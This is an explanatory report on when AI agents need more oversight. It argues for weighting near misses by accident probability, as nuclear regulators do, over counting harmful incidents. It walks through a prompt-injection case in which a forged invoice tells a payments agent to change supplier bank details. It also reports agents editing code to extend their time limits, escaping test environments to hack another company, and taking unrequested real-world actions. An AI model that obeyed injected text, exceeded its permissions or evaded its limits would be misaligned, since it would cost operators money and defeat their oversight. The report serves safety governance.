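# Using near misses rather than incident counts to decide when AI agents need more oversight

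## What does it mean to base oversight on near misses?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending payments or running code, with limited human direction. Oversight is the set of checks that companies place on the agents they run, including human approval of actions, programs that detect odd behaviour, and limits on what an agent can access. Oversight takes time and money, so a company or its regulator needs a rule for deciding when to add more.

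The obvious rule is to add oversight once AI agents have caused severe enough or frequent enough harm. For decades, nuclear regulators have also studied near misses, events that hurt nobody but could have, and weighted each one by how likely it was to have ended in an accident. Nobody has yet validated a rule of that kind for AI agents, but a company could use one to add oversight before anyone gets hurt.

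AI agents need oversight because they can make mistakes at several stages of a task. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In the design they describe, a large language model interprets the user's goal and breaks it into steps, and an action layer carries out the steps with tools, memory and outside services. The agent can misread the goal, plan badly, or misuse a tool while carrying out a sound plan. Passi and Singh expect better agents to make these mistakes less often, but still to make some. The damage depends on what the agent can access. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system and left the computer unusable. They also list bank accounts among the tools agents may hold, and unauthorised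 purchases among the harms to expect.

### A company that lets an agent pay its bills

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to an order and instructs the bank to pay. Three safeguards can keep a bad payment from losing the company money. Software compares the account number on the invoice with the one the company holds for that supplier, and blocks the payment if they differ. An employee in finance approves the payment before it is sent. If money has already gone to the wrong account, the company can ask the bank to recall it, which works only if the recipient has not yet moved the funds. These are barriers, meaning safeguards that can stop a sequence of events before it ends in an accident.

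Now a forged invoice arrives with a line of text telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details before paying. This attack is called prompt injection. Someone plants text where the agent will read it, hoping the agent will treat it as a command. If the agent complies and has permission to edit supplier records, the payee check finds nothing wrong, because both account numbers it compares are now the forger's. The approver may still notice that a familiar supplier has changed banks, or the payment may be recalled in time, but neither is certain.

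In every version of this story, the forger uses the same trick and the agent makes the same mistake. The versions differ only in how far the mistake gets before it stops, and a company that records only losses will have a record of just one of them.

### Incident, near miss, hazard, precursor

Whether the theft that did not happen counts as an "incident" depends on whose definition one uses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, requires harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard has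 the same definition with "could plausibly lead to" in place of "leads to", and the paper explicitly classes near misses as hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats both definitions, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies them to news reports from around the world.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident more broadly, as any event that caused harm or could have, so a near miss is one kind of incident. They use "hazard" for a condition of the system, such as the payments agent's permission to edit supplier records. When that condition is exposed to the outside world, for example because the agent starts reading email from strangers, it becomes what they call a situation, which can lead to a near miss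 or a harm event. So when the approver rejects the forged payment, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under Wei and Heim's.

Wei and Heim add that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that the OECD's survey work had found that regulations and databases differed on whether near misses qualify and whether harm must have occurred. Anyone comparing two incident totals should probably first check how each total treats these two points.

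The narrow sense of "incident" is more useful for comparing a rule based on harm with one based on events that caused no harm. In this sense, which Ezell and colleagues also use, an incident is an event in which an agent's action caused harm. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have done so had circumstances differed slightly. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes near accidents in aviation, nuclear power and health care in similar terms. "Hazard" is less useful once those two terms are defined, because the OECD's sense of the word covers everything that could plausibly lead to harm, from a carelessly granted permission to a payment stopped at the last moment.

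The word "slightly" is imprecise, and people can exploit that deliberately or misapply the word by accident. Tamuz describes two aircraft that nearly collided over La Guardia Airport in New York. The controllers did not report the event because it technically did not fit the formal definition of an operational error. A company that told its staff to report "payments sent to the wrong account" would also leave near misses out of its records, because a payment that the approver rejects is never sent.

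"Precursor" also has a broad and a narrow meaning. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) uses the broad one in its summary of an American workshop for specialists from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power. Its committee counted as precursors all the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents, which it thought of loosely as building blocks. The committee contrasted this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of the word only for events above a set level of severity, such as those with more than a stated probability of an accident. *A Note on Definitions* (2004), an appendix to the same volume, describes a near miss as a case where some of the precursors needed for an accident have happened and a last one has not.

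The narrow meaning of "precursor" is the useful one here because a rule that triggers action needs a cut-off. In this sense, a precursor is an event or fault that forms part of a known path to an accident and raises the accident's probability above a stated threshold. It need not be a near miss. If the payee check fails silently over a weekend and no forged invoice arrives, there has been no near miss, but the company has gone two days with one barrier fewer than it thought.

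It is hard to decide where to set the reporting threshold. The committee warned that if it is too high, people will not report significant events, especially ones nobody anticipated, and that if it is too low, it will produce so many false alarms that staff stop believing in the system. The committee also doubted that anyone could precisely define reportable precursors for relatively new technologies or where no quantitative risk analysis exists, and both conditions apply to AI agents. As a partial remedy, the committee proposed letting people report severe events that match no existing definition.

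### What "more oversight" can consist of

Passi and Singh divide agent oversight into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering, by which they mean setting limits and instructions before the agent starts. For the payments agent, the lightest option is to sample finished payments each month and trace how the agent arrived at them. The company could instead have a person or an automated monitor read the agent's activity as it happens and flag anything suspicious. It could require approval for every payment, or only for payments to new or altered accounts. It could also remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records, or cap its daily spending. The most restrictive option is to suspend the agent and pay bills by hand.

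These options serve different purposes, and a company can easily choose the wrong one. Checking outputs takes little effort but can miss errors in how the agent reached them. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Instead, it used data from a single fly, and because that fly happened to be typical, the answer fell within the permitted tolerance. The error did no harm, but the researchers found it only when they read back through the steps, and a check on the result alone would have missed it.

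Reading the steps takes a lot of time, though. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to do so, producing a log of 7,230 words. Approving every action also removes much of the reason for having an agent. Limits set in advance work only if the agent cannot alter them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

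So tightening oversight is never free, and a rule that did it at every alarm would soon cost more than the agent saves.

### Two rules for deciding when

Under a severity-count threshold, the company increases oversight only after the agent has caused enough harm. It might decide that if the agent loses more than a certain sum, or causes more than a certain number of losses in a quarter, finance will approve every payment individually and the agent will lose its editing rights. Until then, oversight stays the same, whatever mistakes the approver catches.

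Under a precursor rule, the company estimates how probable a loss was in each event where a barrier failed or was needed, given what had already gone wrong, and weights the event accordingly. A forged invoice that the payee check blocks gets a small weight because the approver and the recall could still have prevented a loss, but a forged payment that gets past both the check and the approver before the bank recovers it gets a large one. The company adds up the weights over a period and tightens oversight when the sum exceeds a threshold, even if it has lost no money.

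Real proposals can mix the two. Gomez and colleagues built a scheme of eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One criterion is met when harm reaches a severe level. Another covers a short list of events, such as a developer losing control of a model, whether or not harm has followed. A separate near-miss criterion is met when a narrowly averted incident has revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. One of the ten cases they tested was an exposed database on a platform for agents. The actual harm rated only 2 to 3 out of 5, but exploitation could have raised it to 4 or 5, and the near-miss criterion turned the case into an alert. That criterion is a yes-or-no test, so it does not measure how near the miss was.

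One reason to measure near misses, rather than give them all equal weight, is that there may be so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The ratios may be quite different for agents. But if near misses are anything like that common, a company that weights them equally will spend its attention on minor errors such as mistyped digits.

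One big advantage of using harm as a trigger is that people can usually agree that it happened. A near miss involves harm that did not happen, so somebody has to estimate how likely that harm was, using a model that may be wrong. The National Academy of Engineering committee accepted that decision-makers may find lessons from precursors less persuasive than lessons from accidents. It also knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit study of precursor programmes, though it firmly believed that they often pay for themselves. But a near miss leaves the system intact for inspection, and witnesses may talk more freely when nobody faces a claim for damages.

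### Proof that the safeguards work, or a warning

Suppose the approver spots the forger's account number and rejects the payment. The head of finance says the system worked. The head of security says that a forged invoice fooled the agent, passed the payee check and was stopped only because one employee noticed the account number. Both are right, which is why the National Academy of Engineering committee called harmless precursors "inherently ambiguous."

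In practice, people tend to take near misses as evidence of safety. A Georgetown University news story about research on airline near misses describes an accident in which the pilots of a Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach to a relatively short runway, as they had seen work before. The space shuttle *Columbia* is the better-known case. Insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and pierced the heat protection on the left wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on re-entry. Foam strikes had occurred on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had photographs, and as shuttles kept returning, engineers and managers increasingly treated the strikes as normal. That record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even 65 flights in a row with a strike and no disaster cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a chance of disaster as high as about 4.5% per flight.

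It helps to write down what the payments company is trying to estimate. Its rate of losses is roughly

$$L = r \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

where *r* is how often the agent starts a bad payment, $p_1$ is the chance that the payee check misses it, $p_2$ the chance that the approver then misses it too, and $p_3$ the chance that the recall fails after that. The rejected payment is evidence about several of these at once. It pushes up the estimates of *r* and $p_1$, and it pushes down the estimate of $p_2$. Whether the total goes up or down depends on what the company believed beforehand. If it knew that forgeries were getting past the payee check and had never seen the approver tested, the rejection is good news. If it had thought the payee check caught everything, it has just learned otherwise.

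The factors are also correlated, so the good news is less likely to last. An approver who trusts the payee check looks less carefully, and Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent. The committee similarly noted that formal risk models may wrongly treat two failures as independent. If the failures tend to coincide, they will appear together in a record of precursors more often than the model predicts.

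Barriers that work can also hide the problem. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who phoned doctors to clarify prescriptions and kept careful data on the errors this prevented. But the pharmacy never told the junior doctors or the people training them about the pattern. The payments company is in a similar position if an approver catches every wrong account number and corrects them without reporting them, because the agent keeps making the same errors.

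## What do incident counts and severity thresholds miss?

An approver who corrects wrong account numbers without reporting them is probably not breaking any AI incident law. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require companies to report almost nothing until someone has suffered harm, usually serious harm.

### What the law makes reportable

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents". Article 3(49), quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two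 days for the disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for everything else. Near misses fall outside the definition, though Gomez and colleagues see one partial exception, since a company can infringe somebody's fundamental rights before any further harm follows.

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

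- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

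Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. It is narrow, and a payments agent that changes a supplier's bank details on a forger's instructions would not come close to meeting it. "Catastrophic" is also a high bar. Gomez and colleagues put the threshold at over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. (They also quote the clause on stolen weights with property damage included, which the version in Sidhu and colleagues leaves out.)

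Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't extend reporting to near misses.

New York's RAISE Act originally set its own threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. As amended, it adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The New York law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027 and cut the reporting time to 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

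California's reporting duty falls on the frontier developer, so a company that runs a payments agent on someone else's model seems to have no duty under that law, however much money the agent loses. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, responded to New York's regulation by arguing that openly available models and the agents built on them also urgently need independent incident reporting. They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations.

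### A break-in below the threshold

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. The brief recommends making near misses reportable as well.

European law is less clear. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office because the AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents there. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the hack, since it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that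 serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. As of 30 November 2026, Fischer and Presta knew of no AI breakout that had clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

An agent that breaks into another company has already got past several of its developer's safeguards, which is strong evidence that those safeguards need work. Yet a count of legally reportable incidents in California would have left the break-in out, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on severity thresholds.

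### Smaller thresholds, added together

Legal thresholds can be set lower than 50 casualties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers failures of computer systems at financial firms, and Gomez and colleagues present it as a middle ground between vague definitions and very large numbers. Its thresholds, which a firm can check against its own records, include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, two or more EU member states affected, and a financial impact above €100,000.

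Firms must also add up incidents that share a root cause. Suppose the payments agent worked for an insurer, and three forged invoices cost the insurer €40,000 each. Each loss is below the financial threshold, but all three came from the same weakness, so the insurer must count them together, as €120,000.

Adding losses together would catch a run of moderate losses that California's law would miss, but not a run of near misses. If the approver had rejected all three invoices, the insurer's total would be zero.

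### Ten incidents put through eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues asked whether rules for escalating AI incidents pick out the incidents they are meant to. In their own scheme, an assessor applies eight criteria in order. The assessor checks whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the event, as it might for military systems. If the event involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control, the assessor escalates it immediately. Otherwise, the assessor checks whether the event shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, treats them as a cluster. The remaining criteria are the severity and near-miss tests already mentioned, the type of harm, whether containing it needs international coordination, and whether permanent damage in one country affects others.

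They applied this to ten documented incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time, then varied the details to see when the answer changed. Five cases came out as "escalate": a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used an AI coding tool, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two came out as "alert": the exposed agent database, and a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

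Gomez and colleagues discarded the other three cases. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged ricin plot, and a case of military targeting fell under the scope exclusion. The third was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. They excluded it because AI had not caused the shooting and was only a possible means of detecting the danger. That makes sense for a scheme about harm caused by AI, but somebody studying safeguards would want to keep this case, because the monitor apparently worked and the people who received the warning allegedly did not pass it on.

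The paper identifies four design patterns that lead to under-detection, two of which matter most for agents. One is that laws often require confirmed harm for risks where the developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its model but have no way of finding out what the thief does with it.

Laws also tend to assess each incident alone. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and does not provide for adding incidents up. In the deepfake case, users of the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues thought that one image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole set would reach 4 or 5. But the paper also reports that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. So even with the images grouped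 together, the higher rating seems to have depended partly on judgement.

Some legal thresholds are hard for companies to apply. To apply the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a company would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in its data. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to apply but leave a large gap. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet stays under both the casualty and the damage thresholds.

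The remaining pattern is harm with no clear beginning or end, such as chatbots worsening users' mental health. If the harm is always present, a rule triggered by harm will be triggered either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting when the rate of harm changes abnormally, as financial firms do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance.

The sample is only ten cases, and the authors chose them, designed the scheme and assigned the scores. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Their criticisms of the laws come largely from reading the rules as they stood in April 2026, so the exercise can't show what share of real incidents the laws miss. It is better evidence of how the laws miss incidents, and the Hugging Face breach fits the complaint about confirmed harm fairly well.

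### What Washington has asked for since October

US federal bodies have recently asked developers for more than the state laws do, but have not made it compulsory. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a reporting system.

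The most detailed request came the next day in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

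These definitions are far broader than California's. Hoefer applies them to a case in which an Anthropic model, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, submitted 20 incomplete applications on the real State Department website. The department processed none of them, but the episode looks much like a control incident.

Under the guidance, an action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. So if the payments company's agent pays a forger because of text hidden in an invoice, that would not be classed as a control incident. An unauthorised payment that the agent makes on its own initiative might well be, and the guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions among its examples. The company would want to record both kinds of payment, because either could lose it money.

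The task force has since softened its tone. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relies on an unnamed official, describes a November meeting at which the task force urged agencies to limit penalties so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CIRCIA, a broader federal mandate for reporting cyber incidents, was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

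### Reporting an event and restricting the agent

The legal thresholds above determine when a company must report an incident, but they do not in themselves determine what happens to the agent. A developer could file a fully compliant report with California on the fifteenth day and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

It makes sense to decide separately whether to file a report and whether to restrict an agent, because mistakes in each have different consequences. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, whereas an unnecessary suspension may leave suppliers unpaid. We would therefore expect the threshold for reporting to be lower, but at present a sensible company would have to restrict its agent long before the law required it to report anything.

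The federal guidance recommends that organisations build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after an incident or a near miss, and that they strengthen containment before the agent resumes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. But the guidance leaves each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scoring, and it lists incident severity scores as an area for future work.

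Companies can set their own thresholds for increasing oversight. Security practitioners have drawn up templates in which an agent needs human approval again after a set number of errors in a quarter, and can be given more freedom after a clean quarter. But the numbers are illustrative, and public accounts of a company applying a fixed number to a working agent are hard to find.

### How little a quiet quarter proves

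Suppose the payments company adopts a rule of this kind, and the agent then makes 1,000 payments without a loss. If every payment carries the same independent chance *p* of a loss, the probability of a clean record over *n* payments is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest loss rate that the record leaves plausible, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

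This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, and the 4.5% figure for the space shuttle's foam strikes came from the same reasoning. For the payments agent, the bound is 3 in 1,000, so after 1,000 payments without a loss, the company still cannot rule out an average of three losses per 1,000. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 payments without a loss. If the supplier replaces the agent's underlying model, the company arguably has to start again, because the old payments are evidence about a different system.

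A count is also slow to reveal that things have got worse. Say the company tightens oversight when it has two or more severe incidents in a quarter. The true rate has been 0.5 a quarter, and then it rises to 2, perhaps because forgers have found a better trick. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a quarter, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing fewer than two is

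$$P(0 \text{ or } 1) = e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the rule has about a 41% chance of not firing in a given quarter, even though the agent has become four times as dangerous. If the company checks the total at the end of each quarter, it will have had an average of about 3.4 severe incidents by the time the rule fires.

The company could pick a different number, but it would face a trade-off:

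| Rule for tightening oversight | Chance of firing while the rate is still 0.5 a quarter | Chance of not firing once the rate is 2 a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more severe incidents in a quarter | 39% | 14% |
| 2 or more severe incidents in a quarter | 9% | 41% |
| 5 or more severe incidents in a year | 5% | 10% |

Acting on a single incident catches the change sooner but produces many false alarms. Counting over a year is much more accurate, but at the higher rate the company would suffer eight severe incidents in that time. Real incidents may come in clusters, for instance when one forger sends a batch of invoices. For the same average rate, clustering tends to make quiet quarters more common, so the true figure may be higher than 41%.

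A raw count also ignores exposure, the amount of activity in which something could have gone wrong. If the company doubles the number of payments, it should expect twice as many losses from an equally reliable agent. Dividing losses by payments corrects for this, but the company still has very few losses to learn from.

Nobody can estimate a trend in the most severe harms, such as events that injure more than 50 people. A rule that waits for the first such event before increasing oversight will not protect the people injured in it.

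### The case for counting harm

The main advantage of basing a rule on losses is that losses are hard to dispute. The company, an auditor, an insurer or a court can check the same bank statement to see whether €40,000 has gone, without a model of how forgeries lead to losses. This matters most when the company would rather not tighten oversight. A manager who wants to keep the agent running can argue that a near miss had a 1% chance of ending badly rather than 10%, and that may be hard to disprove.

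Harm is also more visible to outsiders than near misses are. Gomez and colleagues observe that, for most types of AI incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the danger before it does damage, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Once an agent has broken into another company, that company may notice. According to GovAI, the public learned about the agent breakouts of 2026 partly through disclosures by companies that rogue agents had breached. A regulator using a harm-based rule can therefore get some of its evidence from victims, while one using near misses would depend much more on the developer's own records and honesty.

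Even so, people can dispute a count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. If one forger defrauds the payments company three times in a quarter, the company reaches a threshold of two incidents if each fraud counts separately, but not if all three count as one.

People also have to notice harm before they can count it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A larger share of incidents may go unnoticed when agents escape from test environments. Johnson writes that many researchers at the frontier AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of such escapes might have occurred over the summer of 2026.

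## How does nuclear regulation turn a near miss into an accident probability?

Nuclear regulators have even less harm to count than the payments company, because reactor cores very rarely melt. So the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to study the faults and breakdowns that plant operators report, and to estimate how likely each one was to lead to core damage.

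### A recommendation, then an accident

The Reactor Safety Study, completed in 1975, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. Such an assessment lists the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the probability of each. In 1978, a review group usually known as the Lewis Committee recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make more use of data from working plants. It wanted the agency to use the same method to analyse potentially significant sequences and precursors as they appeared.

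In March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The precursor programme began that summer, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) says the agency's special inquiry into the accident concluded that the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically.

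Sattison thinks the timing was unfortunate. People urgently wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same accident, so the programme concentrated on scoring individual events after they happened. Broader goals, such as ranking types of precursor by how often they occur, got less attention. An organisation that designs a precursor rule for AI agents just after a serious incident could easily narrow its focus in the same way.

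For the programme's first report, published in 1982, analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They used crude risk models, with one set of event trees for each of the two American reactor designs. Each set covered only four initiating events, such as a loss of power from the grid. The NRC's analysts now use a separate model for each plant.

### From an event report to a risk estimate

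The programme can only analyse events that the NRC knows about. US law requires plant operators to report failures of safety functions and departures from the terms of their NRC licences. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute" because NRC inspectors work at every plant and the penalties for hiding an event are severe. AI regulators have no similar system.

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports first, and NRC figures suggest that the engineers discard about 85% of them. They keep a report if it describes an emergency shutdown with complications, an initiating event that could lead to core damage, or a safety system that could not do its job. They also keep any other report of an event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage.

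An NRC analyst then reviews each remaining event. Often a quick calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough. If a pump was only partly working, for example, the analyst can assume it was not working at all for the longest plausible time. If the risk is still below the programme's threshold, the event is not a precursor.

The rest get a detailed analysis. The analyst works out what happened, compares it with the plant's risk model and changes the model to match, for example by marking a failed pump as unavailable. The first calculation assumes the crew fixes nothing. The analyst then considers what repairs or workarounds the crew could have managed in time.

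Plant operators have an interest in claiming that their staff would have prevented an accident, and the NRC asks them for evidence. To get credit for a backup pump, an operator must show that the plant had a procedure for using it, the crew had trained on it, and there would have been enough time. The NRC gives no credit for equipment that was not in place when the event happened.

A second analyst and a branch chief check the work. If the event qualifies as a precursor, more senior managers review it too, and the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment. Before 2024, the NRC sent operators only the riskier precursors to review.

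### A small event tree

An event tree follows an initiating event through the success or failure of each barrier. Suppose a storm cuts a reactor off from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still produces heat, and the cooling pumps need electricity. Either of the plant's two diesel generators can run the pumps. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power another way. In this invented example, each diesel has a 3% chance of failing, and the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time.

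| Diesel A | Diesel B | Crew restores power in time | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.97 |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.00081 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00009 |

So if all we know is that the plant has lost grid power, the probability of core damage is $9 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 1 in 11,000.

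Now suppose that diesel A fails to start, but diesel B starts and the pumps keep running. The analyst sets the failure probability of diesel A to 1, because it did fail, and leaves the other two numbers alone:

$$1 \times 0.03 \times 0.1 = 3 \times 10^{-3}$$

This is the conditional core damage probability, the NRC's measure for initiating events. It is the probability of core damage, given the initiating event and whatever else had already gone wrong. Here it is about 1 in 330.

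The analyst gives diesel B a 3% chance of failing, even though it worked, because setting that probability to zero would make the answer zero for this event and every other event that ended safely. The calculation is meant to measure how much protection the plant had left once diesel A failed, which was one diesel of ordinary reliability and a crew that might or might not have restored power. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) calls this approach "failure memory", since the analyst keeps the observed failures in the calculation but gives equipment that worked its usual chance of failing.

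The approach also limits how far an analyst can speculate. If pump A failed, the analyst cannot base the main estimate on pump B failing instead, even if that would have been more dangerous.

A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows why analysts should count the chance that the steps that worked could have failed. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes how a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling equipment for one reactor and much of it for another. Workers kept the reactors cool by fetching cable from a warehouse and rigging up power to other pumps. But the plant wasn't required to stock that cable, and one mistake could have used up the little time the workers had. Neither core melted, but the NRC put the conditional core damage probability at about 40%.

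Multiplying the probabilities as in the table is correct only if the barriers fail independently. If contaminated fuel stopped diesel A, it may well stop diesel B too. Raising diesel B's failure probability from 3% to 30% to account for this would make the result ten times higher. By 2008, the NRC had estimates of such common-cause failures for 42 kinds of component.

The invented result is close to a real one. During a storm in 1996, the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina lost outside power. Both diesel generators started, but a faulty breaker kept one from powering its circuits for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC estimated a conditional core damage probability of $2 \times 10^{-3}$.

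### Faults that nothing called on

Many faults come to light before anything goes wrong. Suppose there was no storm, but a routine test reveals that diesel A had been broken for the past 90 days. This is a degraded condition, so the analyst has to include the chance that the plant would have needed the diesel during that time. Say there was a 1% chance of losing grid power in those 90 days. The probability of core damage with diesel A broken was

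$$0.01 \times 1 \times 0.03 \times 0.1 = 3 \times 10^{-5}$$

With diesel A in its usual state, it would have been

$$0.01 \times 0.03 \times 0.03 \times 0.1 = 9 \times 10^{-7}$$

The difference, about $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$, is the increase in core damage probability, which the NRC uses as its measure for degraded conditions. It subtracts the second figure because a plant in perfect order still carries some risk, and the broken diesel only adds to it. If a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while some equipment is degraded, analysts calculate both measures and use the higher one.

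The accident probability depends heavily on how long a fault lasts. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar 2 reactor in Tennessee closed a valve by mistake, disabling one of two cooling systems while the other was out for maintenance. The plant had neither for four minutes, until the operator reopened the valve, and the NRC rated the safety significance as very low. One broken diesel generator can add more risk than that if nobody notices it for months. The 2008 guidance caps the period that analysts consider at one year.

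### When two faults overlap

Suppose that during those 90 days, staff took diesel B out of service for five days of maintenance, unaware that diesel A was broken. For those five days, the plant had no working diesel at all. The NRC uses the term "windowed event" for faults that overlap in time, and its analysts split the period into parts and add up the results:

| Period | Calculation | Probability of core damage |
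|---|---|---|
| 85 days with only diesel A out | 0.01 × (85/90) × 0.03 × 0.1 | $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 5 days with both diesels out | 0.01 × (5/90) × 0.1 | $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| All 90 days | | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |

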